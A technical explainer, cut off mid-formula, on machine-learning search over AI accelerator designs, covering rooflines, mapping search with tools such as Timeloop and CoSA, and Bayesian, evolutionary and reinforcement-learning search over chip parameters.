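# Machine-learning search over AI accelerator architectures and hardware-software co-design

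## AI accelerators and the choices their designers make

An AI accelerator is a chip, or part of a chip, that mainly does neural-network arithmetic. Most of that arithmetic is matrix multiplication. Each layer of a network multiplies the previous layer's output by a grid of learned numbers, called weights. Graphics processors (GPUs) are the most common accelerators and bring in roughly 80% of the market's revenue, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026). Google, Amazon and a number of start-ups make more specialised chips.

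Google's accelerator is the Tensor Processing Unit, or TPU. Jouppi, Young and colleagues (2017), in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*, trace it to a 2013 forecast that Google would have to double its datacenters if people used voice search for three minutes a day. A team designed, verified, built and installed the first TPU in 15 months. On Google's production workloads, it ran about 15 to 30 times as fast as the GPU and the general-purpose processor of its day. The chip's layout accounts for a good part of this speedup. Data buffers took up 37% of the chip and arithmetic units 30%, while control logic, which is much larger in a general-purpose processor, took up 2%.

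The chip's designers had to choose those percentages. More multipliers leave less room for memory, and both draw power. Engineers compare these trade-offs in terms of power, performance and area (PPA). In machine-learning search over architectures, a program makes some of these choices. Following a single multiplication through a chip is the easiest way to see what the program must choose.

### One multiplication, from memory and back

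The weights start in off-chip memory. In a datacenter accelerator this is usually high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips beside the processor. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) lists 288 GB of HBM for Google's TPU 8i and 384 MB of faster memory on the chip itself, a ratio of 750 to one. *How to Think About TPUs*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* by Google DeepMind engineers, puts the bandwidth of on-chip memory at about 22 times that of HBM. The accelerator can also use the host computer's memory, which on the older TPU v4 is close to 100 times slower to reach than HBM. Engineers call this arrangement, from small and fast to large and slow, the memory hierarchy.

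The multiplication then runs as follows.

1. The chip copies a block of weights and a block of inputs from HBM into its on-chip buffers.
2. It loads the weights into a grid of multiply-add units, one weight to a unit.
3. The inputs stream in from one side. Each unit multiplies the passing input by its weight, adds the product to a running sum from the unit above, and sends the sum down and the input along.
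4. Finished sums leave at the bottom edge. Other circuits apply whatever simple function the layer needs, and the chip writes the result back to a buffer or to HBM.

The grid is a systolic array. Kung (1982), in *Why Systolic Architectures?*, compared the memory to a heart that pumps data through the cells, and argued for the design because memory bandwidth limits speed. If a memory delivers 10 million bytes a second and every operation needs two new bytes, the machine can do at most 5 million operations a second, however fast its circuits are. To go faster, it has to use each byte more than once. The first TPU's array measured 256 by 256 cells and used each input in 256 multiply-adds as it crossed, so the 256 inputs that entered in one clock cycle supplied 65,536 multiply-adds.

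Reusing data also saves energy. Patel and Singh put the energy needed to fetch 64 bits from off-chip memory at 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, compared with a few picojoules for one arithmetic operation. These figures are for a fairly old manufacturing process, so the ratio matters more than the values.

Software controls much of this traffic. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, such as a matrix product, on the accelerator. A compiler turns the neural network into a series of kernels and schedules the copying so that the next block of data arrives while the array is processing the current one. By default, each kernel reads its inputs from off-chip memory and writes its outputs back there. Zhang, Huda and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Full-Stack Search Technique for Domain Optimized Deep Learning Accelerators* that this is wasteful when the next kernel needs the same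 numbers immediately. Compilers therefore fuse neighbouring operations and keep the intermediate results on the chip. How large to make the blocks (tiling) and which data to keep in place while the rest moves (dataflow) are themselves search problems.

### The roofline

Whether the array stays busy comes down to a comparison between arithmetic and memory traffic. Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2008), in *Roofline*, put it in one formula:

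**attainable speed = min(peak arithmetic rate, operations per byte × memory bandwidth)**

"Operations per byte" is the number of arithmetic operations a program does for each byte it moves to or from off-chip memory. Engineers also call it operational or arithmetic intensity. The formula is called the roofline model because its graph of speed against intensity slopes upward and then becomes flat, like a roof. The slope ends at the ridge point, where intensity equals the peak rate divided by the bandwidth. Programs with lower intensity are memory-bound, and those with higher intensity are compute-bound.

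A hypothetical chip that does 200 trillion operations a second and reads 1 trillion bytes a second has a ridge point of 200 operations per byte, a little under the 240 of Google's TPU v5e. If it runs a layer of 10,000 by 10,000 weights at two bytes each, the weights take up 200 MB.

When the layer processes 1,000 tokens at once (a token is a word or piece of a word), each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 200 billion operations. The chip moves 200 MB of weights and another 40 MB of inputs and outputs, so it does about 830 operations per byte. It runs at its full 200 trillion operations a second and finishes in one millisecond. The layer is compute-bound, so faster memory would not speed it up.

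If the input is a single token instead of a thousand, the arithmetic shrinks to 200 million operations, but the chip must still read all 200 MB of weights. At one operation per byte, the formula gives a maximum of 1 trillion operations a second, half a percent of the peak. The layer takes 0.2 milliseconds, a fifth of the time it takes for a thousand tokens, and doubling the number of multipliers would not make it faster.

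*All About Rooflines*, in *How To Scale Your Model*, shows that a layer's arithmetic intensity is about the number of tokens it processes together. Multiplying a B × D matrix by a D × F matrix in two-byte numbers, where B is the number of tokens, gives BDF / (BD + DF + BF) operations per byte, which is roughly B when B is much smaller than D and F. A layer needs about 240 tokens to be compute-bound on a TPU v5e and nearly 300 on Nvidia's H100 GPU.

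Serving a language model involves both compute-bound and memory-bound work. During prefill, the model reads the whole prompt in parallel, which is often compute-bound. During decode, it writes its answer one token at a time, and every token requires another pass over the weights. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026) estimates that decode performs about two operations per byte of weights, which leaves most of a GPU's arithmetic units idle. Memory bandwidth also sets a minimum time per token. If a model with 200 billion two-byte parameters is spread over 32 TPU v4 chips, each chip has to read 12.5 GB per token. *How To Scale Your Model* calculates that this takes around 10 milliseconds, however fast the arithmetic is.

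Operators partly solve the problem by batching requests, so that the chip reads the weights once for many users. Batching helps much less with the key-value (KV) cache, because each conversation has its own. The cache stores intermediate results from earlier tokens, which attention rereads at every step. At two bytes per number, its size in bytes is 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × tokens × 2. For Meta's LLaMA-2 7B, Patel and Singh calculate 2.1 GB at 4,000 tokens and 68.7 GB at 128,000, which is five times the size of the weights. The larger figure only illustrates the scaling, since some of their models don't accept a context that long. LLaMA-3 8B, a model of similar size in which groups of attention heads share keys and values, would need 17.2 GB at 128,000 tokens, a fourfold reduction that comes from the network's design and applies on any chip.

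*Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) reports that the 64-bit arithmetic rate of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold. It also says that, as of January 2026, nobody had designed a GPU or TPU solely for language-model inference, the running of finished models. In April 2026 Google split its eighth TPU generation into two chips, TPU 8t aimed at training and TPU 8i at serving, though both can do either job. Compared with 8t, 8i has a fifth less peak arithmetic, a third more bandwidth and three times the on-chip memory. Google sized that memory for the KV caches of reasoning models, according to Vahdat in *Our eighth generation TPUs*. Dividing peak 4-bit arithmetic by bandwidth gives a ridge point of about 1,930 operations per byte for 8t and 1,170 for 8i. Even the lower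 figure is hundreds of times the operations per byte that a single conversation supplies during decode, so 8i still depends on batching and on its large on-chip memory.

### The layers of choice

The decisions behind such a system fall into layers.

| Layer | What someone has to choose |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic circuits | How the logic gates in an adder or multiplier fit together |
| Chip parameters | Number and shape of arrays, buffer sizes, memory channels |
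| Mapping | Order, tiling and placement of a layer's operations on the chip |
| Compiler | Which operations to fuse, and which data to keep on the chip |
| Number format | How many bits each weight and each activation gets |
| Neural network | Layers, widths, attention heads |
| Division across chips | Which part of the model sits where, and how the chips connect |

A good choice at one level of the hardware-software stack can make a choice at another level less efficient. The fourth and fifth TPU generations had arrays of 128 by 128 units, while the sixth and seventh have arrays of 256 by 256. MaxText's *Customizing model configs for TPUs*, a guide to Google's open-source training code, warns that 128-wide matrix products, which suited the older arrays, run at half efficiency on the larger ones. It advises model builders to make layer widths multiples of 256.

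Number formats also shift the roofline. If the weights are stored in one byte instead of two and the arithmetic is unchanged, the TPU v5e becomes compute-bound at 120 tokens instead of 240. Narrower numbers also allow smaller circuits. According to figures cited by Jouppi and colleagues, an 8-bit integer multiplication can take a sixth of the energy and area of a 16-bit floating-point multiplication. Links between chips have rooflines too. When two TPUs split a matrix product and exchange partial sums over a typical link, the arithmetic takes longer than the transfer only if the matrices' shared dimension is above roughly 8,750, whatever the batch size.

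Because the layers interact, a thorough search would have to try their options in combination, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Zhang and colleagues describe a chip with 16 parameters, most of them restricted to powers of two. Four of these set the width and height of the grid of processing elements and of the array inside each one. Each of the four has nine options, which gives 9 × 9 × 9 × 9 = 6,561 designs. Adding three buffer sizes with eleven options each brings the total to 8.7 million. All 16 parameters together give about 10¹³ designs, and a program that tested a thousand a second would need about three centuries to finish.

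That count covers only the chip. For a mid-sized image network, Zhang and colleagues estimate about 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible mappings and 10³⁰⁰ ways of fusing operations, so the full design space (the set of all combinations) comes to about 10²³⁰⁰. This figure somewhat overstates the difficulty because it includes every unconstrained mapping, sensible or not, while their own search uses only mapping schemes with a good record. Even the smaller space is too large to enumerate.

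### Propose, estimate, update

Search methods for accelerators follow the same loop. A proposer picks a design, an estimator predicts its speed and the resources it would need, and the proposer uses the result to pick the next design. The loop runs until the search budget runs out or the designs stop improving.

Zhang and colleagues search for the settings *h* that minimise *f(h, w)* for a given set of workloads *w*, where *f* is any function of power, area and speed. The chip's area and rated thermal power must stay under set limits, and the compiler must find a way to run every workload on it. A general-purpose optimiser called Vizier proposes settings, a simulator estimates their results, and the cycle repeats for thousands of trials.

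Search methods differ most in how they use earlier results to choose new designs. Random search doesn't use them. Evolutionary search keeps a population of designs, recombines the better ones and changes a few settings at random. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the results so far as a fast substitute for evaluating designs, then uses it to decide whether to refine a promising region or sample an unfamiliar one.

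*Machine Learning for Computer Architecture* (Yazdanbakhsh, 2021) describes a Google design space of about 500 million possible chips. Many of them could not run the target networks, and often the only way to find that out was to run the whole compiler.

The objective *f* needs as much scrutiny as the search method, because a search will exploit whatever the objective leaves out. Datacenter operators care about performance per total cost of ownership, which includes purchase, power and upkeep. Cost data are secret, so Zhang and colleagues used performance per watt of rated thermal power (Perf/TDP), which closely tracks performance per total cost of ownership. Dean and Vahdat (2023), in *Exciting Directions for ML Models and the Implications for Computing Hardware*, considered even cost of ownership inadequate once electricity supply limits what a company can install, and proposed performance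 per average watt and per tonne of carbon dioxide. The same candidate designs could rank differently under each of these measures.

### What an estimate costs

Estimators range from a line of arithmetic to a finished chip, and the accurate ones are slow and expensive.

Analytical models, such as the roofline, need the least computation. *LIMINAL* (2025), a somewhat more detailed model of decode speed, describes hardware by its arithmetic rate, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and the delay in synchronising chips. A computer can evaluate such formulas almost instantly, even for chips that do not exist. But they leave out most of what slows real chips, such as stalls and inefficient schedules. Chips also tend to fall short of their advertised peak. *How To Scale Your Model* reports that Nvidia's H100 and B200 usually reach 80–85% of theirs, and TPUs about 95%.

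A cycle-level simulator models a chip running a program one clock tick at a time, so it catches many of those stalls. Yazdanbakhsh reports that one simulation can take hours, and describes experiments that used about 4,000 trials per run. If each trial took an hour and they ran one after another, a run would take more than five months. This is why so much of the research tries to use fewer trials or estimates that take less computation.

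For synthesis, engineers write register-transfer-level (RTL) code, which specifies what the circuit stores and computes in each clock cycle. Synthesis software translates this code into logic gates that a particular factory can make. The resulting figures for area, power and clock speed are far more reliable than a simulator's estimates. But if a design is only a list of 16 parameters, a person or a program must first write the RTL. Engineers can avoid this step by calibrating the faster model against real chips, as Zhang and colleagues did by fitting their power and area estimates to production designs. If they have the RTL, engineers can also run the design on an emulator, a machine that imitates the circuit in hardware. Dean and Vahdat suggest doing this with automatically produced designs, including those that nobody intends to manufacture.

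Mistakes in a chip design are very costly to fix after tape-out, when the finished design is sent for manufacture. Dean and Vahdat put the industry's best practice at about three years from idea to production: 6 to 12 months for exploration, 12 for implementation, 6 for tape-out and 12 more to reach production. Zhang and colleagues count 12.5 engineer-years of labour for Simba, a research test chip, and 117 for Tesla's self-driving chip. They use the average, 65, as their guess for a datacenter accelerator, which is rough because the two projects have so little in common.

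The three years matter to any search, however good its estimator, because the program optimises the design for the networks its users supply at the time of the search, while the chip will spend its working life running networks developed later.

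## Automatic search for how a layer runs on a chip

A chip's circuits are fixed once it is built, but software decides how each new layer runs on them. This decision, called the layer's mapping, sets how to cut the data into blocks, what order to process them in, and which arithmetic units work on which part. A compiler needs a mapping for every layer of every new network. A program that searches over chip designs also needs a mapping of each layer for every candidate chip, because a chip's speed depends on how the software uses it.

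### Tiles, loop order and placement

A program multiplies an input matrix by a weight matrix using three nested loops, over the rows of the first, the columns of the second and their shared dimension. Each step adds one product to a running sum. Two 4096 × 4096 matrices have 16.8 million elements each, too many for most on-chip buffers, so the mapping cuts them into tiles.

Suppose a chip multiplies two N × N matrices using square tiles of side T. It keeps each output tile in its buffer until the sums are complete, while reading a strip of inputs T rows high and a strip of weights T columns wide. The two strips hold 2NT elements, and there are (N/T)² output tiles, so the chip reads 2N³/T elements in total. For N = 4096, that is about 1.07 billion elements with T = 128 and 268 million with T = 512. But the buffer must hold an input tile, a weight tile and an output tile, which together take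 up about 49,000 elements with T = 128 and 786,000 with T = 512. A mapping whose tiles don't fit in the buffer is invalid.

Rectangular tiles can use that space better than square ones. An output tile of 1024 × 512, with inputs and weights loaded in slices 128 deep, takes up 721,000 elements and cuts the reads to 201 million.

The order of the loops also determines which data stays in place. In the mappings so far, the sums stay in place while inputs and weights move, which is called an output-stationary dataflow. A weight-stationary order holds a tile of weights while all the matching inputs pass by, so the chip reads each weight only once. But if the buffer can't hold all the unfinished sums, the chip has to write them to memory and read them back later.

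The table applies these mappings to the hypothetical chip from the roofline example, which does 200 trillion operations and moves 1 trillion bytes per second. Each element takes two bytes, and the traffic includes writing the outputs. The arithmetic takes 0.69 milliseconds in every row.

| Mapping | Buffer needed (elements) | Off-chip traffic (elements) | Memory time | Layer time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
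| 128 × 128 tiles, output-stationary | 49,000 | 1,091 million | 2.18 ms | 2.18 ms |
| 512 × 512 tiles, weight-stationary | 786,000 | 403 million | 0.81 ms | 0.81 ms |
| 512 × 512 tiles, output-stationary | 786,000 | 285 million | 0.57 ms | 0.69 ms |
| 1024 × 512 output tiles, output-stationary | 721,000 | 218 million | 0.44 ms | 0.69 ms |

The last mapping saves energy but no time, because the layer is already compute-bound. Many researchers therefore minimise the energy-delay product (EDP), which is energy multiplied by time.

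Dataflow can differ from one memory level to the next. The first TPU kept weights fixed inside its array, regardless of the order of tiles in the buffers above. Row-stationary dataflow, which MIT researchers developed for their Eyeriss chip, suits convolutions, where a small filter slides across an image. Each processing element keeps one row of the filter, slides a row of the image past it and accumulates a row of sums, so it reuses all three kinds of data. Some chips hard-wire part of the mapping to keep the hardware simple. *A Formalism of DNN Accelerator Flexibility* (2022) compares this to overfitting, since different layers run best with different mappings.

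Spatial placement determines which loop steps run at the same time on different processing elements. *CoSA* (Huang, Kang and colleagues, 2021) compared placements of one layer on 16 elements and found a 4.3-fold gap between the best and the worst. The best placement divided the work along three dimensions at once, which no simple rule such as "divide by output channel" would produce. For another layer, loop order alone made a 1.7-fold difference. Among 40,000 valid mappings of a layer from ResNet-50, an image network, the fastest ran 7.2 times as fast as the slowest.

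A convolution has seven loops, which can be ordered in 5,040 ways, and this number multiplies with each memory level. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Sample-Efficient Deep Neural Network Mapping* (2025) counts about 25 million orders for two levels and 128 billion for three, not counting the choice of tile sizes.

### How Timeloop and MAESTRO score a mapping

Most mapping searches use an analytical cost model. *Demystifying Map Space Exploration for NPUs* (2022) lists Timeloop and MAESTRO among the most widely used and says that such models take milliseconds per mapping. Timeloop describes a mapping as nested loops. MAESTRO starts from the data that each processing element holds at each step and works out how much of it the chip can reuse. Gilbert, Sze and colleagues (2026), in *The Turbo-Charged Mapper*, write out a loop-based calculation whose results match Timeloop's:

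1. Multiply the lengths of the inner loops that run over a tile to get the tile's size.
2. Multiply the lengths of the outer loops to get the number of times the chip fetches a tile.
3. Multiply size by fetches to get the traffic, and divide by the memory's bandwidth to get the time.
4. Take the longest of the memory times and the arithmetic time as the time for the layer.
5. Multiply the accesses to each memory by the energy per access, and add the energy of the arithmetic.

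In the output-stationary example with T = 512, each input tile has 262,144 elements and the three outer loops have eight steps each, so the chip makes 512 fetches and reads 134 million elements, half the 268 million above. Step 4 uses the roofline model again, with one slope for each memory level. It assumes that copying and computing overlap perfectly, and it doesn't model congestion on the network that links the processing elements.

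### Why the search is hard

A small change to a mapping can abruptly change its efficiency. In *Mind Mappings*, Hegde, Tsai and colleagues (2021) give the example of a 1 KB filter. If the mapping reserves slightly less than 1 KB for it, the chip has to split the filter and fetch other data several times, and energy use jumps. Their plot of EDP against two tile sizes has many spikes and many local minima that are not the global minimum. They also drew a million random mappings from the spaces of several convolution layers. The average mapping used 44 times the theoretical minimum energy, with a standard deviation of 231.

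The choices also depend on one another, so a tiling that works well with one loop order may work badly with another. This makes it risky to fix one choice and then optimise the next.

### Four kinds of search

**Random and pruned search.** The version of Timeloop's built-in search program that Huang and colleagues tested picks a tiling at random, discards loop orders that duplicate others, and scores the remaining mappings. Each of 32 threads stops after 500 valid mappings in a row without an improvement. On average, the program sampled 67 million mappings per layer, scored about 16,000 valid ones, and took 380 seconds. Random sampling without pruning found valid mappings at about the same rate, five in 20,000 tries.

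GAMMA, which Kao and Krishna of Georgia Tech published in 2020, applies genetic search to mappings and scores them with an analytical model. In the later *DiGamma*, Kao, Pellauer and colleagues extend the method to choose the chip's resources at the same time. Genetic algorithms combine parts of two mappings, but Hegde and colleagues point out that good parts often don't make a good whole when tiling and loop order depend on each other. In their tests, a genetic algorithm did worse than simulated annealing, which changes a single mapping step by step and sometimes accepts a worse one to avoid getting stuck. However, they used a general-purpose genetic library, so the result is weak evidence about GAMMA itself.

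**Constrained optimisation.** CoSA turns the choice of mapping into an optimisation problem for a standard solver. It splits each loop length into prime factors, and the solver assigns each factor a memory level, a place in the loop order, and either parallel or sequential execution. For the 4096 × 4096 product, each of the three loops has twelve factors of two. A tile fits its buffer if the product of its factors is no larger than the buffer. Products of unknowns are hard for such solvers, so CoSA takes logarithms to turn them into sums. If the buffer has room for 262,144 (2¹⁸) weights, the weight tile can have at most 18 factors of two.

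The solver then looks for the best weighted mix of full buffers, few computing steps and little data traffic. Huang and colleagues tested CoSA on layers from four sets of neural networks, mostly for image tasks, using a simulated chip modelled on Simba. CoSA took 4.2 seconds per layer, one-ninetieth of the time Timeloop's search took. By Timeloop's own estimates, CoSA's mappings ran 1.5 times as fast as those from Timeloop's search and 5.2 times as fast as the best of five random ones. On a more detailed simulator that included congestion in the on-chip network, they ran 2.5 times as fast as those from Timeloop's search. Part of that speedup comes from CoSA's objective rather than its search method, since the objective includes on-chip network traffic, much of which Timeloop's model leaves out. On a simulated chip with four times as many processing elements, CoSA's mappings were only 1.1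 times as fast as those from Timeloop's search, by Timeloop's estimates. CoSA's solution is optimal only for its weighted mix, which is a proxy for real speed, and Timeloop's search did better on a few layers.

**Gradient descent through a learned surrogate.** Gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, needs a smooth function, but EDP doesn't vary smoothly from one mapping to another. Hegde and colleagues trained a nine-layer neural network, called a surrogate, on 10 million random mappings to approximate Timeloop's results. The surrogate predicts the energy spent at each memory level, the share of arithmetic units in use and the number of clock cycles. Predicting these separately cut the mean squared error in EDP by a factor of 33 compared with predicting EDP directly. The search then holds the surrogate fixed and uses its gradient to adjust the mapping toward a lower predicted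 EDP. After each step it moves to the nearest valid mapping, and it occasionally tries a random one to avoid getting stuck.

Hegde and colleagues compared the method with three others on six convolution layers and two tensor algebra problems, using a simulated chip with 256 processing elements. They averaged the results over 100 runs.

| Baseline | Reduction in EDP, equal steps | Reduction in EDP, equal time |
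|---|---|---|
| Simulated annealing | 1.40× | 3.16× |
| Genetic algorithm | 1.76× | 4.19× |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.29× | 2.90× |

The advantage at equal time is larger mainly because the surrogate runs much faster than Timeloop. The comparison leaves out the time needed to train the surrogate, which is worthwhile if a compiler maps many layers onto one chip. Each chip needs its own surrogate, so the method is less suited to comparing thousands of candidate chips. A later section covers the wider uses of learned cost models in compilers.

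Each of these tests used different layers, chips and baselines. *Demystifying Map Space Exploration for NPUs* observes that there are dozens of mapping programs, each claimed to beat others, but little systematic comparison between them.

### Measuring the searches against the true optimum

Hegde and colleagues could compare their mappings only with a theoretical minimum that is probably unreachable, and their results averaged 5.3 times that minimum. Gilbert and colleagues found a way to compute the optimum according to the cost model. For one step of attention in GPT-3 6.7B on a chip like Google's TPU v4i, there are about 10³⁷ mappings. There are only 16 choices of which tiles each memory holds and for how long, but about 10¹⁵ loop orders and 10²² tile shapes. The program, TCM, goes through the 16 choices first. For each one, most loop orders move exactly the same data as some other order,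 so TCM keeps only one from each matching group. It also removes loops that add traffic or buffer space without benefit, and drops partly chosen tile shapes as soon as another is at least as good in every respect. It finishes in 17 seconds on a single processor thread.

The table shows the EDP that Gilbert and colleagues found for other methods, as a multiple of the lowest possible EDP. LOMA is an earlier program that fills the arithmetic units first and then optimises one memory level at a time.

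| Search time | Timeloop, random | Timeloop, told to fill the array | LOMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 seconds | 16,444 | 3.81 | 1.28 |
| About 3 minutes | 1,126 | 1.41 | 1.28 |
| About 28 minutes | 116 | 1.41 | 1.28 |
| About 5 hours | 6.48 | 1.12 | 1.21 |

One rule from human experts, to keep every arithmetic unit busy, helped random search more than a thousandfold increase in computing time did. The size of a reported gain over "Timeloop" therefore depends heavily on how the researchers set up "Timeloop". The best mapping here happens to follow the rule, but on other chips the rule could exclude the best mapping.

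### When a poor mapping hides a good chip

These errors matter most when engineers use a mapping program to choose hardware. Gilbert and colleagues varied the main on-chip buffer of their simulated TPU from 64 kB to 16 MB and compared the designs by energy × area × delay. A small buffer means the chip must fetch data repeatedly from off-chip memory, while a large one takes up more area and uses more energy per access. With optimal mappings, the best size was between 512 kB and 1 MB.

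The other two programs led to different chips, even with ten times as long to search. Timeloop with the array-filling rule gave its best result with a 16 MB buffer, mainly because valid mappings are easier to find in a bigger buffer. LOMA found no valid mapping below 1 MB and gave its best result at 4 MB. These choices were 16% and 6% off the optimum. The losses are modest, but an engineer who trusted the Timeloop result would have built at least 16 times as much buffer as the workload needed. To avoid this, some researchers search for the chip and the mapping together.

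### Mapping language models

Neighbouring steps of a language model can have opposite optimal mappings. In GPT-3, all conversations in a batch use the same weights to compute attention queries, so the optimal mapping puts the loop over conversations innermost to reuse those weights. The next step compares each conversation's queries with its own keys. Conversations share no data in this step, so the optimal mapping puts the same loop outermost.

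Work from 2025 and 2026 also uses language models to run the search. *LLM-Box* (Pandit, Jain and colleagues) combines a language-model agent with a conventional black-box optimiser, a program that uses only the score of each design it tries. The agent looks up results from earlier searches, suggests starting points, and filters out the optimiser's proposals that are unlikely to work. The goal is a Pareto frontier, the set of configurations in which any improvement on one measure worsens another. The volume of possible results covered by LLM-Box's frontier was within 3% of that from an exhaustive search, with 40 to 150 times fewer simulations. Compared with a well-known optimiser, LLM-Box was 2% more accurate with a twentieth of the trials. It could also apply what it had learned to unseen models and hardware. *Autocomp* uses a language model to optimise the accelerator's code directly, guided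 by expert knowledge and feedback from the hardware.

How much the agent helps probably depends on what it already knows. *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026) gave language models optimisation problems without telling them what they were optimising, showing them only the allowed range and their earlier results. The models often moved in a nearly straight line, and either found a solution quickly or kept pursuing a poor region. LLM-Box is partly protected against this failure because it keeps the conventional optimiser and gives the agent past data.

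LLM-Box did less well in an outside test. *Mechanistic Critics for Sample-Efficient NPU Design-Space Exploration* (He, Xue and colleagues, 2026) used it as a baseline for six language models in 16 settings each. LLM-Box found the best or joint-best prefill latency in 25 of the 96 cases, while Bayesian optimisation did so in 51 with a similar number of simulations. For decode latency, LLM-Box did so in 72 cases and Bayesian optimisation in 95. However, the test used LLM-Box to search for chip parameters, and Pandit and colleagues designed it to find mappings.

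## Searching chip parameters when each simulation is expensive

A mapping program can test millions of options because an analytical model scores each one in milliseconds. Searching over chip designs takes longer if engineers want the accuracy of a cycle-level simulator, and the compiler must also map each test network onto each candidate chip. Such a search may be limited to a few thousand trials.

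The search program represents a chip as a vector, or list, of settings. *Apollo* (Yazdanbakhsh, Angermueller and colleagues, 2021) uses ten settings to describe a Google accelerator for small devices outside the datacenter. The settings are the width and height of the grid of processing elements, the number of cores in each element, the number of lanes in each core, five memory sizes, and the off-chip bandwidth. Each has 4 to 11 permitted values, which gives 452,760,000 possible designs.

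Most of these designs are infeasible, because they exceed the area limit or the compiler fails on one of the networks. When Yazdanbakhsh and colleagues searched for a chip of at most 6.8 mm² that could run seven networks, only 0.9% of random designs qualified. An infeasible trial uses up part of the budget without giving a speed, so they scored it as zero.

### Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation uses its statistical model, or surrogate, to choose each trial:

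1. Simulate a few designs and record their scores.
2. Fit the surrogate, usually a Gaussian process. For any untested design it gives an expected score μ and a standard deviation σ, which tends to be larger for designs unlike those already tested.
3. Calculate how much each candidate should improve on the best score so far, *b*.
4. Simulate the candidate with the largest expected improvement, add the result to the data and return to step 2.

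The expected improvement counts only the cases in which the candidate beats *b*:

**expected improvement = (μ − b) Φ(z) + σ φ(z), where z = (μ − b) / σ**

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and φ(z) is the height of its bell curve at z. Suppose the best design so far scores 1.00. A candidate with an expected score of 1.02 and a standard deviation of 0.01 has an expected improvement of 0.020. A second candidate, with an expected score of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.15, has an expected improvement of 0.038. The program simulates the second candidate because it could beat the current best by a lot, even though it has only a 37% chance of beating it at all.

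Google's Vizier, which Zhang and colleagues also used, works this way by default. On the Apollo problem, only 1.2% of its proposals were feasible, and Yazdanbakhsh reports that it tended to get stuck in infeasible regions. This is probably partly because a Gaussian process usually predicts similar scores for similar chips, while here one small change can reduce a good chip's score to zero.

### Evolutionary search

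The evolutionary search in Apollo keeps a population of 100 designs. It discards every design, however good, after a fixed number of rounds to prevent the population from converging too early. Once it has found a few feasible designs, it mostly tests variations on them.

Yazdanbakhsh and colleagues compared five methods with 4,096 trials per run and repeated each run five times. One, model-based optimisation, fits several kinds of regression model and combines the accurate ones. Another, P3BO, runs several methods side by side, shares data among them and gives more trials to those that have done well.

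| Method | Feasible proposals | Distinct proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.9% | 100% |
| Vizier | 1.2% | 98% |
| Evolutionary | 36% | 89% |
| P3BO | 35% | 85% |
| Model-based | 80% | 24% |

Model-based optimisation was the best at avoiding infeasible chips, but it kept proposing the same designs, and its final ones were slower than those from the other learned methods. P3BO did best overall. Its chips improved on Vizier's by 6.2% with an area limit of 6.8 mm², 16.6% with 5.8 mm² and 24.6% with 4.8 mm².

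The advantage was small when the constraints were loose. With one network at a time and no area limit, P3BO and evolutionary search beat Vizier by an average of 4.3%. But in the runs that Yazdanbakhsh plots, which score speed per unit of area, Vizier's best chip scored highest at 1.14, followed by P3BO at 1.13, evolutionary search at 1.10 and random search at 0.96.

The team also used engineers' knowledge to cut the space to about 3,000 plausible chips and tested those. P3BO matched the best of them with fewer evaluations. Under the 6.8 mm² limit, it found a slightly better chip with 3 MB of memory, a size the engineers had excluded by starting their range at 4 MB. The small memory left room for more arithmetic units, which suited the image networks.

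Old trials can also help a new search. When Yazdanbakhsh and colleagues gave Vizier 100 results from the 6.8 mm² problem, its best score on the 4.8 mm² problem rose from about 0.8 to about 1.0.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent makes a series of choices and learns from rewards. *ConfuciuX* (Kao, Jeong and Krishna, 2020) applied this method to a chip that holds a whole network at once, with its processing elements and buffers divided among the layers. MobileNet-V2, an image network, has 52 layers, and there are about 10⁷² ways to divide 128 elements and 128 buffers among them.

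1. The agent, a small recurrent neural network, reads the shape of the next layer and its own choice for the previous one.
2. It picks one of 12 levels for the number of processing elements and one of 12 for buffer size.
3. MAESTRO estimates the layer's latency or energy, and the program subtracts the area or power used from the budget.
4. If the budget holds, the reward is the margin by which this layer beats the worst layer result seen so far. If it doesn't, the round ends with a penalty equal to the sum of the round's rewards.
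5. At the end of the round, training makes the choices with above-average rewards more likely.

The penalty grows with the rewards because no fixed penalty would suit latencies and energies that differ by orders of magnitude. After the agent settles on a design, a genetic algorithm refines it in small steps, for example by changing 64 processing elements to 60 or 68.

Kao and colleagues gave each search method 5,000 rounds to minimise latency for MobileNet-V2. With a loose area budget, an ordinary genetic algorithm did as well as ConfuciuX's reinforcement-learning agent, at 21 million clock cycles. With a tight budget, the agent reached 32 million cycles, compared with 71 million for random search and 72 million for Bayesian optimisation, and the genetic algorithm found no valid design. When they halved the tight budget, grid search was the only conventional method to find a valid design,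 and its chip took more than nine times as long as the agent's. Other reinforcement-learning algorithms also found valid designs, and the best matched the agent's latency. Kao and colleagues report that ConfuciuX converged 4.7 to 24 times as fast as the alternatives across their tests.

The agent has an information advantage because it receives the result for each layer and learns which choice exceeded the budget. It also needs a fast estimator such as MAESTRO, since a run of 5,000 rounds can require 260,000 layer estimates. A simulator that takes hours would be too slow.

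### Learning from logged simulations

These searches normally start again when the networks or the area limit change, even though earlier searches produced thousands of results. In *Data-Driven Offline Optimization For Architecting Hardware Accelerators*, Kumar, Yazdanbakhsh and colleagues (2021) built PRIME, which uses such results to design chips without new simulations during the search. They used a design space the same size as Apollo's and nine networks, seven for images and two for the encoder and decoder of a speech recogniser. For each network, they simulated random designs and kept only the infeasible ones and the slowest feasible ones, which numbered between 557 and 7,697.

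A neural network trained to predict latency, called a surrogate, is unreliable for chips unlike those in the log, and some of its predictions are much too low. A search for the chip with the lowest prediction will find these errors. For M4, one of Google's object-detection networks, the chip ranked best by an ordinary surrogate took 1,140 milliseconds in simulation, although the log already contained one that took 780.

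PRIME changes the quantity that training minimises:

**loss = average of (f(x) − y)² − α × average of f(x⁻) − β × average of f(x′)**

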